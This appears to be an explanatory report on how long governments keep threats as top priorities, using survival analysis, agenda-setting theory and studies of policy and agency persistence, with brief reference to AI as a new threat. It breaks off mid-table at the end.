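# How long priority threats stay on policy agendas, and what that implies for AI

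## What counts as a priority threat, and how its duration is measured

Governments keep official lists of threats, and the threat at the top changes from time to time. In the United States, communism, drugs, terrorism, cyberattacks and China have each ranked at or near the top, and in 2026 intelligence services in several countries treated artificial intelligence as a serious security threat. Political scientists study these changes as part of agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get attention and others do not. How long a threat stays a priority matters to anyone who has to plan around it, such as a ministry hiring staff or a legislature drafting powers that may remain in force after concern fades.

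Suppose a government announces this year that some danger is now its leading threat. We can estimate the chance of three outcomes: that the danger still ranks first, that official documents still name it at all, and that it still has its own office with legal powers to match. Estimating each one at one, five and ten years gives nine probabilities, and we have no reason to expect them to be similar.

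### Agendas and designations

An agenda is the set of problems that a public, the press or a government is attending to at a given time. The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon, who considers a problem to be on the government's agenda when officials "are paying some serious attention" to it. Pollsters measure the public's agenda with the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the most important problem facing their country. Researchers usually measure the media's agenda by counting stories.

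Researchers sometimes substitute one of these measures for another, usually because newspaper counts are easier to get. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, note that quantitative policy studies some twenty years earlier commonly treated media attention as public attention, which they call a confusion. They also describe how attention can sustain itself. In the United States in the mid-1980s, rising crime brought more coverage and public concern, which led to more lawmaking. The lawmaking brought more coverage, and the cycle continued after the crime rate had stopped rising. The time a threat spends on an agenda therefore measures how long it receives attention, and the danger itself may ease years before that attention ends or persist for years after.

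Even within government, a threat's measured duration depends on which activity one counts. Baumgartner and Timmermans (2012), in *Analyzing Patterns of Government Attention and What Drives Them*, present the Comparative Agendas Project, whose scholars sort the actions of governments and parliaments by topic over decades. They report that parliamentary questions and hearings follow events more or less in proportion, while laws and budgets change rarely and then sharply, because changing them is harder. A threat will probably seem to last a shorter time in a count of hearings than in a count of statutes. The length of the record also matters. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones note in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* that abrupt shifts are few, so a short stretch of any policy's history is most likely to show only slow drift.

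A designation is an official act or statement that names something a priority threat. It is narrower than an agenda, and its duration is much easier to measure because it leaves a dated document. Forms of designation differ in what it takes to end them.

| Form of designation | What the government does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking in an assessment | An intelligence service publishes its view of the main threats | The next edition puts the threat lower or leaves it out |
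| Priority in a strategy | The government says what it will concentrate on | The next strategy drops it |
| Legal emergency | A president or cabinet declares one and gains special powers | It lapses without renewal, or someone terminates it |
| Dedicated body | The government sets up an office for the threat | Someone has to abolish or merge the office |

The U.S. Code's section on *National intelligence strategy* requires the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the country's intelligence agencies, to produce a strategy every four years. The next section requires a yearly report to Congress on worldwide threats. Neither section requires a ranking, so readers have to infer the top threat from the order of the chapters or from the wording, and two careful readers can disagree.

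The duration of a declared emergency can be measured with less inference. The U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense* lets the president use certain economic powers against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad only after declaring an emergency over that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration. Under the National Emergencies Act (*50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*), the emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice that it continues and sends the notice to Congress. Every such emergency therefore has an exact start date and, if it is over, an exact end date. An office, by contrast, normally continues until someone acts to end it.

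### Demotion, replacement and removal

In an invented country, the intelligence service publishes a ranked threat assessment every January. In 2000 the service puts railway sabotage first. In 2001 parliament creates a Railway Security Office and gives it powers to search freight and tap telephones. In 2004 crop disease takes first place and railway sabotage drops to third. In 2012 the assessment no longer mentions railways. In 2026 the office is still open and still has its powers.

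Railway sabotage held first place as a priority threat for four years and was named in the assessment for twelve. The office and its powers have lasted twenty-five years so far. An observer could correctly conclude from this record that threats come and go quickly or that they hardly ever go away, depending on whether they looked at the top of the ranking or counted offices.

This report uses separate terms for these events. A demotion occurs when a threat loses first place but the government still names it, as in 2004. A replacement occurs when another threat takes first place, as crop disease also did in 2004. The two don't always occur together. If the service had stopped ranking threats in 2004 and listed them alphabetically, railway sabotage would have been demoted but not replaced. A removal occurs when the government stops naming the threat or ends the legal declaration. Railway sabotage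 left the assessment in 2012, but the law of 2001 is still in force, so anyone who claims that a threat was removed has to say which document it left.

A spell is an unbroken period in one status. Issues sometimes return to the assessment after disappearing from it. If railway sabotage returned in 2030, that would start a second spell rather than lengthen the first.

Changed labels cause more trouble than threats that return. If the 2008 edition had folded railway sabotage into "attacks on transport", there would be no correct answer to whether the spell had ended. The analyst can only fix a rule in advance and apply it to every case. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) insist that a study state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes, and they recommend an end-point that nobody can misclassify.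 Death from any cause is therefore a safer end-point than death from a particular disease. By the same reasoning, the end of a legal emergency is safer than a loss of priority, although it may be less interesting.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting point for a forecast. If ten threats have reached first place in assessments like the invented country's and four still held it five years later, the base rate for still being in first place after five years is 40%.

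A forecaster starts with a base rate and only then asks what is special about the case. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, includes instructions to choose the best reference class, give a base rate for it that ignores everything particular to the question, and then list reasons why the true probability may be higher or lower. The instructions also ask for the most specific base rate that the forecaster can still be confident in. For example, a forecast of whether a particular democracy will go to war next year should start from how often democracies go to war in a year, rather than how often countries in general do.

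That advice has a drawback when cases are scarce. The class of every threat that any government has named is large, but most of those threats were never near first place. The class of new technologies that reached first place seems much closer to AI, but it may contain almost no cases. Which class to prefer depends on what cases are in the record.

### Measuring duration when some spells have not ended

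Counting survivors is harder with threats because many spells are still running when the data end. Statisticians call these spells censored, and only their minimum length is known. The Railway Security Office, for example, has lasted at least twenty-five years.

The standard remedy comes from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). The method divides a long survival into short steps, estimates the chance of getting through each step from all the cases still under observation at that point, and multiplies these chances together. A censored case counts in every step until it is no longer observed. The estimated chance of lasting beyond time *t* is the product of (*n* − *d*)/*n* over every time up to *t* at which at least one spell ended, where *n* is the number of spells under observation just before that time and *d* is the number that ended at it.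 The plot of this estimate against time is the survival curve.

Here are six spells in first place from several imaginary countries. Four ended after 1, 4, 6 and 9 years, and two are still running after 3 and 12 years.

| Year | Spells under observation just before | What happens | Share surviving the step | Estimated chance of lasting beyond this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | One ends | 5/6 | 83% |
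| 3 | 5 | One passes out of view, still running | none to compute | 83% |
| 4 | 4 | One ends | 3/4 | 63% |
| 6 | 3 | One ends | 2/3 | 42% |
| 9 | 2 | One ends | 1/2 | 21% |
| 12 | 1 | One passes out of view, still running | none to compute | unknown, at most 21% |

The figure for year 4 is 5/6 × 3/4, or 0.625. Multiplying by 2/3 gives 0.417, and halving that gives 0.208. The curve is flat between endings, so the estimates for one, five and ten years are 83%, 63% and 21%. No spell remains under observation after year 12, so the method gives no single estimate beyond that point. Kaplan and Meier say only that the true figure then lies between zero and the last estimate.

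The curve also applies to a threat that has already been in first place for some time. If a threat has survived its fourth year there, its chance of surviving its tenth is the estimate for year ten divided by the estimate for year four, 0.208/0.625, or one in three.

The obvious shortcut is to drop the two unfinished spells because nobody knows how long they will last. Others are to treat them as if they ended on the last day of the data, or to assume that they will outlast the forecast.

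| Treatment of the two unfinished spells | Beyond 1 year | Beyond 5 years | Beyond 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Count them as ended when the data stop | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Assume they last more than 10 years | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 83% | 63% | 21% |

Long spells are more likely than short ones to be still running when the data stop, so dropping unfinished cases tends to remove the long ones. In this data set, dropping them leads to the conclusion that no leading threat lasts ten years, even though one has already lasted twelve.

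A historian who collects only the threats that governments have finished with will underestimate how long threats stay on the agenda, and collecting more such cases does not help. In *The effect of ignoring censoring in survival analysis*, Bouaziz simulated lifetimes with a true average of 5 and left half of them unfinished. The average of the finished ones was about 2.2 too low. With only a tenth unfinished, it was still about 0.26 too low, and larger samples did not reduce the error. He also recalls two studies that looked only at people who had already died and concluded that right-handers outlive left-handers by nine years, which later work refuted.

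A cruder summary is the annual exit rate, the chance that a threat holding a status this year will lose it by next year. The six spells add up to 35 years of observation and contain four endings, or about 11% a year. If that rate never changed, 55% of spells would last beyond five years and 30% beyond ten. The curve gives 63% and 21%, because the endings in this example cluster later on. A single rate is convenient when there are too few cases for a curve, but it assumes that a threat is as likely to lose its status in its first year at the top as in its ninth. Leaving out the unfinished spells distorts the rate too, since four endings in the remaining 20 years give 20% a year, nearly double.

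With only six cases, the standard error from Kaplan and Meier's formula is about 21 percentage points at five years and 18 at ten, so the ten-year estimate of 21% is barely distinguishable from zero. Real collections of leading threats don't contain many more cases.

The method also makes assumptions that data on threats can easily violate. Censored cases, which pass out of view before they end, must be as likely to end later as the cases that remain, as Clark and colleagues explain. This assumption fails if a government stops publishing its assessment just as it loses interest in the top threat. Cases that enter the study early and late must also have the same chances of survival, as D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a surgical technique that changes partway through a study of patients after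 an operation, which would violate this assumption. A study of threat designations could have the same problem if emergency law changes or governments start to publish threat lists regularly.

The start of a threat's time as a priority can be as hard to date as its end. If a threat already ranks first in the first edition of a series of assessments, readers can't tell from the series how long it had held that position. A threat that rose and fell before the first edition leaves no trace in the series.

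The multiplication assumes that spells in first place end independently of one another. But only one threat can rank first in a country at a time, so one spell ends when the next begins, and a single war or attack can cause both. Pooling several countries adds fewer independent cases than it appears to, because allied governments respond to the same events and read each other's assessments.

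## The view that priority threats give way to new ones

A common view is that whatever threat a government puts first this year will soon lose priority and another will replace it. This view combines the claim that attention to any threat fades, whether or not the danger has passed, with the claim that a new threat takes its place. Either claim can be true without the other. In the invented country with the Railway Security Office, people might have lost interest in railway sabotage with no new threat to worry about, or crop disease might have displaced it while they were still afraid to take the train.

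The two claims lead to different forecasts. If attention decays by itself, a leading threat is likely to lose its place once people get used to it. If only a rival threat can displace it, a forecaster needs to know how often serious rivals appear, and a threat with no rivals could remain the top priority for decades.

### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of fading attention in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). He argued that the American public rarely concentrates on one domestic issue for long, even if it is important and still largely unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

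1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this stage than when the public became interested.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
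3. **Realizing the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and large sacrifices, often because millions of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars produce smog and congestion, for example, but people want to drive.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering the second stage.
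5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programs that the government created at the height of concern almost always persist.

In Downs's fourth stage, attention fades and then moves to a new issue. People lose interest because of the costs and the boredom, and the next issue then has the advantage of being new. Downs says another issue is "usually" arriving by then, so a case in which attention faded and no new issue followed would not contradict him.

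Downs writes that the length of the cycle's stages may vary with the issue, and he gives no figures. A threat could fall from first place after eighteen months or after twenty years and still fit the cycle, so we can't use it to make a one-, five- or ten-year estimate.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. Those that do generally have three features to some degree. The problem hurts a minority, usually under 15% of the population, much more than it hurts everyone else. It results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And it isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is.

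Downs was writing about domestic problems, and foreign threats share only some of the features he described. Terrorism fits in that it directly injures very few people. But voters have less reason to ignore a hostile state's missiles than to ignore smog, which is a side effect of driving, something most of them enjoy. Wars and bombings are also exciting in Downs's sense. He observed that public interest in the problems behind the riots dropped sharply once the riots stopped or television stopped showing them so intensively. By that reasoning, a threat that keeps producing dramatic events could hold attention for a long time, while one the public knows mainly from experts' warnings could lose it quickly.

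Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs based the cycle on his own perception of the environmental issue rather than on data. They looked for it in the structure of the U.S. government, using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Defense had 61% of its changes in the 1940s, and the environment had 67% of its changes in the 1970s and early 1980s. Government activity therefore seems to come in bursts, but the burst in defense coincided with a world war, so its end can be explained without public boredom.

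In the five policy areas Peters and Hogwood compared, activity was also 66% higher, on average, after the peak decade than before it. Downs had expected something like this, because he thought an issue that had been through the cycle would keep more attention than one the public had never discovered. Opinion on his own example, the environment, followed a similar course. Resources for the Future, in *Environment an enduring concern*, reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named as the biggest, although support for environmental protection had lasted. The issue seems to have lost priority without dropping off the agenda.

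### Competition for a limited agenda

A threat can also lose its place because another issue takes its audience. The communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu modelled this in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), which treats agenda-setting as a zero-sum game in which one issue can rise only if others fall. He argues that everyone involved has limited room for issues. A network newscast of the time fitted 12 to 15 stories into about 22 minutes, and *The New York Times* ran about eight on its front page. People who were allowed to name as many important problems as they liked named no more than four or five on average.

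The model follows the share of the public that names a given issue as the most important problem. Coverage of that issue wins over some of the people who had been naming other issues, which Zhu calls recruitment. Coverage of the other issues takes some of its own people away, which he calls defection. The change in the issue's share is recruitment minus defection:

Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Q*) − *c* Σ(*N* × *P*)

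*P* is the share of people naming the main issue, and *M* is the amount of news about it. *Q* is the share naming a competing issue, and *N* is the amount of news about that issue. The sums run over all the competing issues, and all variables on the right-hand side are from the previous period. The coefficients *b* and *c*, which the analyst estimates from data, measure how strongly coverage affects which issue people name.

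Suppose that 20% of the public name railway sabotage and 10% name crop disease. Last week the news carried 5 stories on sabotage and 20 on crop disease, and both coefficients are 0.01. Sabotage gains 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points from crop disease and loses 0.01 × 20 × 20 = 4 points to it. Sabotage therefore falls to 16.5%, and crop disease rises to 13.5%. Crop disease's net gain equals sabotage's net loss because the two coefficients are equal.

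The formula has no term for public boredom. If competing issues got no coverage, *N* would be zero and concern about sabotage would never fall, however old the story was. In Zhu's model, therefore, concern about an issue falls only when other issues displace it, which is nearly the opposite of Downs's account.

The old issue doesn't vanish either. If the news kept carrying 5 and 20 stories a week, the shares in the example would settle at 6% and 24%, in proportion to the coverage. How long a threat stays on top depends on how long the news covers it more than competing issues. The model takes that coverage as given, so, like the issue-attention cycle, it doesn't predict how long a threat will stay there.

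Zhu tested the model on three issues that competed for Americans' attention between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He measured public concern with sixteen national polls that asked the most-important-problem question, and coverage by counting stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening newscasts. He then estimated a separate coefficient for each pairing, which measures how strongly coverage of one issue led people who had been naming another to name it instead.

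| Coverage of | People who had named | Coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | Gulf conflict | 0.53 | Drew them away |
| Gulf conflict | Deficit | 0.47 | Drew them away |
| Deficit | Recession | −0.10 | Added to their number |
| Gulf conflict | Recession | −0.11 | Added to their number |
| Recession | Deficit | 0.05 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Recession | Gulf conflict | about 0.2 | Not distinguishable from zero |

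War news drew people's attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again when the military build-up made war look imminent. In between, around the government shutdown of October 1990, deficit news drew attention away from the war.

The recession was an exception to this pattern. News about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu calls this one-way attraction. He also mentions a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which the issues either didn't interact or reinforced each other. Threats could plausibly reinforce each other too. If officials say a new threat makes an old one worse, news about the new one may keep the old one on the agenda.

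Zhu concludes that competition is the norm because four of his six coefficients have the sign he predicted. Only two of those four are statistically significant, and both concern the same pair of issues. The data are also thin. He filled in 48 weeks of public opinion by drawing straight lines between the sixteen polls, and his three issues made up only 40% of the answers people gave. He acknowledges that totals for the whole public can't prove that individuals switched from one issue to another. The test is decent evidence that two big stories can draw attention from each other from month to month, but it provides little evidence about whether a government will still rank a threat first in five years.

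Zhu extends the argument to policymakers, whose attention is also limited, and proposes measuring their priorities by how they divide the budget. This step is weaker because the budget itself can grow, even though its shares must add up to 100%, and because he tested only news coverage and public opinion.

### Whether something always takes the vacant place

Downs and Zhu both describe threats that lose attention while the danger may remain. In *Quiet Cataclysm*, the political scientist John Mueller (1995) considered what happens after a danger has gone. When Harry Truman left the presidency in 1953, he looked forward to "a wonderful golden age" once the world had overcome the communist threat. Mueller observed that the threat had since collapsed, but hardly anyone seemed to be enjoying a golden age. In the mid-1980s, between 20% and 37% of Americans told pollsters that the prospect of war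 was the country's most important problem. By 1989, only 2% did. Mueller argued that people responded by giving lesser troubles more importance, and that "the catastrophe quota will always remain comfortably full".

His best-known example is James Woolsey's 1993 testimony as the nominee to head the Central Intelligence Agency. Woolsey said the United States had killed a large dragon but now lived in a jungle full of poisonous snakes. He listed the spread of weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles, ethnic hatreds, the drug trade, terrorism, dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and new economic and environmental problems.

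Mueller replied that the same threats had existed alongside the Soviet one. John Kennedy had warned in 1960 that there might be up to twenty nuclear-armed states by 1964. Dependence on Middle Eastern oil had worried people since at least 1973. Terrorism had declined since the late Cold War, and over the previous decade it had killed fewer Americans than lightning. Mueller also hinted that a future intelligence chief had an interest in finding new threats.

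He describes several ways people make lesser troubles look bigger. They remember the past as simpler than it was, so the present seems unusually chaotic. They concentrate on Europe, where civil war had returned, and overlook Latin America and East Asia, which had become more peaceful. They change definitions. Jimmy Carter announced in 1992 that 35 "major wars" were under way, counting any conflict that had killed at least 1,000 people. "Weapons of mass destruction" once meant nuclear weapons and came to include chemical ones, which kill far less effectively. They also raise their standards, for example by treating turbulence anywhere as a failure of world order.

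If Mueller is right, the threat that replaces the leading one usually comes from lower down the existing list. Forecasters could therefore find the candidates in today's official documents.

But a quota like this is very hard to refute. Mueller's examples of what filled it include cable television regulation, an excess of choice in the shops, and "uncertainty". If all of these count, the quota could never go unfilled. He quotes officials, scholars and columnists who were worried after the Cold War, but he doesn't count how many warnings such people had issued before. The claim would be testable if it specified a quantity, such as the number of threats that official assessments name or the share of the public that names any foreign danger. Mueller's poll figures show how far fear of war fell, but not which other fears rose. Woolsey's list also had no leading threat. This evidence suggests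 that the Soviet threat lost first place and no single threat replaced it, at least in the first few years.

Mueller's point about definitions and standards has experimental support. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of how people classify things as those things become rarer. In the first, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. At first, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually cut that share to 6% for some students. By the last 200 dots, these students were calling dots blue that they had rejected at the start. Students who saw a steady mix judged the dots as they had before.

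The effect persisted even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. It appeared whether blue dots became rarer suddenly or gradually. When the researchers made blue dots more common, the effect reversed and people became stricter about what they called blue.

Two further studies used harder judgments. In one, participants saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. When faces that other people had rated as threatening became rare after the first 200, participants began to classify neutral faces as threats more often. In the other, participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare after the first 96, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

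These results fit the idea that people keep finding trouble as trouble declines. They give less support to the idea that new threats replace old ones, because the participants stretched a category they already had instead of adopting a new one. Similarly, a counterterrorism office that finds fewer plots might start to count lesser offenses as terrorism. Terrorism would then keep its name and perhaps its rank among threats. So the tendency that keeps Mueller's quota full could also make individual threats last longer on the agenda.

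Laboratory judgments also differ greatly from government priorities. The participants judged one item at a time and never ranked threats or divided money between them. They had to keep answering the same question until the session ended, whereas a government can stop asking. Psychologists studying visual search have also found an effect in the opposite direction, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Levari and colleagues suggest that well-meaning organizations may fail to notice their own success. This seems most plausible for bodies that look for only one kind of problem, and less plausible for a cabinet choosing among many.

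Samuel Huntington, another political scientist, offered a reason why a country might need a new threat to replace an old one. Huntington (1997) argued in *The Erosion of American National Interests* that a nation's interests derive from its identity, and that American identity had disintegrated without an enemy to define it against. He thought multiculturalism and weaker assimilation of immigrants had made this worse. Without a shared identity, he wrote, the country was letting commercial and ethnic interests run its foreign policy. He advised it to scale back its involvement abroad until a new threat restored its sense of purpose.

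That argument explains the demand for a new enemy, but it also implies that a country can go without one. Wilson Quarterly's *In Search of Interests* summarizes Huntington's view, six years after the Soviet Union dissolved, that foreign-policy specialists had searched frantically for a purpose comparable to the Cold War and had failed to find one. Mueller saw a full quota in the same decade because he counted any trouble that people worried about, whereas Huntington was looking for one enemy large enough to organize a country's foreign policy around. An enemy of that size may take years to appear, even though people always have smaller worries.

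Later writers disagreed on whether a new enemy had appeared. Rothkopf (2012), in *The Enemy Within*, described the United States as engaged in "a relentless search for enemies" since the Cold War. Four years later, The National Interest's *Does America Need an Enemy?* blamed American discord partly on the lack of a foreign threat. It compared the country to Rome, which, according to the historian Sallust, turned on itself after destroying Carthage. Both pieces came out more than a decade after the attacks of September 2001 had made terrorism a leading American concern. Perhaps terrorism was too small a threat to count as the new enemy. But if analysts can decide that afterwards, no sequence of events could contradict the claim that a new threat replaces the old one. A fair test therefore has to define in advance what counts as a replacement and how soon it must appear.

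## The view that priority threats accumulate

The opposing view is that governments rarely stop working on a threat. When a threat loses first place, its office, budget and laws remain, and the next threat gets its own. The list of threats that a government has the staff and powers to fight therefore keeps growing, whichever one ranks first.

This view is consistent with what Downs wrote about public boredom, since he also expected agencies and programs to outlast the public's interest. Fading attention may help protect these agencies and programs, because few politicians campaign to close an office that voters have forgotten.

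### How attention leaves a structure behind

In the invented country, parliament created the Railway Security Office when railway sabotage was the top-ranked threat and votes for the office were easy to find. Its director and staff will stay until someone abolishes the office or merges it with another. Officials usually draft a budget from last year's figures, so the office's funding continues unless someone argues for a cut. Its search and wiretap powers are in a law with no expiry date, so only another act of parliament can remove them.

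By 2004 the office also had a constituency, meaning people who would lose something if it closed. Its staff wanted to keep their jobs, a manufacturer sold it scanners, and police forces had come to rely on the wiretaps. Supporters like these can help an agency survive. In the 1980s and 1990s the U.S. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment. It also tried and failed to abolish the National Endowment for the Arts, which had an active network of supporters.

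Then crop disease became the top priority. Ending any part of the railway program now required a decision from politicians who were busy with crops. The savings would be small, and the politicians would be blamed if a bomb went off on a train the following year. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) describes a similar case in Britain. Press reports suggested that the government elected in 2010 was considering abolishing the Food Standards Agency. The government kept the agency but took away its responsibility for food labelling and authenticity. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to those changes.

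In *Political learning from rare events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) add that closing an agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. A politician who isn't sure the danger has passed therefore has a reason to wait.

An office continues by default, whereas a threat stays in a ranking only if the next assessment names it again. We should therefore expect offices and laws to accumulate more than ranked threats do. The three threat centres at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, fit that expectation. But measures that expire by default can also last, since presidents have kept some American emergencies going for decades by renewing them every year.

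### How long policies last after a close vote

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff directly measured the persistence of policies in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900, meaning those decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing (typically 50%).

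Freitas-Groff compared policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, a method called regression discontinuity design. Whether a measure gets 49.8% or 50.2% of the vote is close to luck, so the two groups should be alike in everything except the result. If they differ decades later, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Counting how many old laws survive wouldn't show whether passing them made a difference, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last.

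A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. He estimates that passing raised a policy's chance of being in force by over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. Many of the narrowly defeated policies passed within a few years or decades, and then the number levelled off. Advocates often try again after a defeat. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that municipalities where a land-conservation referendum barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums each.

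The 80% figure is the right one for forecasting whether a law will still exist. The 40-point gap measures how much the original vote mattered, and it is smaller because some of the defeated policies became law anyway.

These policies don't seem to last only because they are too trivial to repeal. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and also used official fiscal projections, and neither measure predicted persistence. When he dropped policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect got larger. His data best fit the explanation that interest in a policy peaks around the vote and then returns to its usual low level, so nobody reopens the question. He found no evidence that people change their minds once a policy is in force, or that policies build their own support.

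That is a problem for the part of the accumulation argument that relies on constituencies. If the same holds for security offices, the Railway Security Office survives because parliament has stopped thinking about trains, and the scanner manufacturer's lobbying has little effect.

Policies persisted less if they were likely to attract more interest after the referendum, directly affected more people, or got more news coverage before the election season. Freitas-Groff doesn't consider the effect of later interest dramatic. His study measures persistence as how much more likely a policy is to be in effect later if it passed than if it failed. Lower persistence can therefore mean that voters repealed what they had passed or that they later adopted what they had rejected. For example, a parliament that narrowly rejected a counterterrorism law might pass it after the next attack. The law would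 then be in force, even though the original vote had no lasting effect.

Close referendums also differ greatly from security designations. Voters in a referendum accept or reject a fixed text, whereas a government can cut an office's staff by a tenth without a public vote. Freitas-Groff found hints that policies with more room for bargaining persist less. In the congressional cases he examined, defeated proposals often passed later in a weaker form. But his smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums show a broadly similar pattern, and he cites research that found even lower repeal rates for executive orders. It seems reasonable to infer that security laws tend to outlast the alarm that produced them, but we have no good reason to expect exactly 80% of them to last a century.

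### Whether agencies die

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies were practically immortal. Herbert Kaufman tested this in 1976 by checking how many of the agencies within U.S. executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 27, or about 15%, had disappeared.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's sample was biased toward durable agencies. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would have existed in neither of Kaufman's two years, so he would not have counted it. Agencies inside cabinet departments may also be safer than independent ones. Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual* to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure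 in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Lewis's data contain 6,550 agency-years, one for each calendar year an agency existed. Dividing the 251 endings by that total gives an annual exit rate of about 3.8%. The other two records imply much lower rates if we assume the risk was the same every year.

| Group | Record | Implied annual exit rate | Chance of lasting 10 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
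| State policies that barely passed (Freitas-Groff) | Just under 80% in place after 100 years | 0.2% | 98% |
| Agencies alive in 1923 (Kaufman) | 85% still alive after 50 years | 0.3% | 97% |
| Agencies created from 1946 to 1997 (Lewis) | 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years | 3.8% | 68% |

Lewis's rate is the most relevant of the three for a new security office because he followed agencies from their creation. The comparison with state policies is rough, but it suggests that legal powers outlast the bodies that first use them.

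Agencies can accumulate even when they close at a high rate. Lewis notes that the total number of agencies grew steadily over the same period, because the government created them faster than it ended them. Suppose that a country gives each new leading threat its own office, that a new threat takes first place every four years, and that offices close at 3.8% a year. The number of offices levels off when openings equal closings, at 0.25/0.038, or between six and seven, and it gets halfway there in about 18 years. Although most of the offices eventually close, the country still has several for threats that no longer rank first.

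Politics has a large effect on which agencies are ended. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of being ended was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Having a separate line in the budget made no clear difference, which weakens that part of the mechanism, although many foreign affairs and defense agencies don't have one.

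War raised the risk to about two and a half times its peacetime level, because presidents reshuffled agencies to mobilize. This counts against the accumulation view for security threats. If a new threat is alarming enough, a government may break up the offices it made for old ones.

The effect of elections differs between countries. Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, and found that a change of party made no difference to the risk. *The Politics of Structural Reform*, a thesis on 142 Norwegian agencies between 1980 and 2014, reports a much higher risk after a change of government.

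Greasley and Hanretty also give a median age at termination of ten years. That figure leaves out agencies that had not yet been terminated, so it makes British agencies look shorter-lived than they are.

These studies leave open whether an agency is safer while its issue is high on the agenda. To test this, Yeşilkağit and Timmermans, in *Agency Duration under Political Pressure*, combined a dataset of Dutch public agencies with the yearly Queen's Speeches, in which the government set out its plans, to see whether an issue's rise on the political agenda changed the agencies' risk of ending. Their abstract gives no result, and the effect could plausibly go either way, since attention may bring an agency more money or a minister who wants to reorganize it.

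The closest British evidence suggests that attention can put an agency at risk. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers try to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers created, and that high media attention to an agency strengthens this tendency. Agencies that performed poorly against their targets were no more likely to be ended. The effect of media attention fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies last longer when people lose interest in them.

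### What a surviving office still does

An office can survive on paper long after it stops working on the threat that led to its creation, and it can also disappear while its work continues. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. *Adverse consequences of the politics of agency design for presidential management* gives two cases closer to security. The United States Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency stopped being separate agencies in 1999, when the government moved their functions into the State Department.

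How many agencies die therefore depends on what researchers count as a death, as *Political time in public bureaucracies* (2023) points out in reviewing this literature. Lewis treated an agency as alive if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency, and as dead if the government eliminated it along with its functions or if its name, location and function all changed. Greasley and Hanretty also counted mergers and replacements as deaths, because they wanted to know when outsiders would have to reconsider what to expect from a regulator. Applying Lewis's rule to the Railway Security Office shows how much an agency's survival can differ from continued work on the threat.

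| What happens to the office | Status under Lewis's rule | Work on railway sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| It shrinks to two employees who have no cases | Alive | Almost none |
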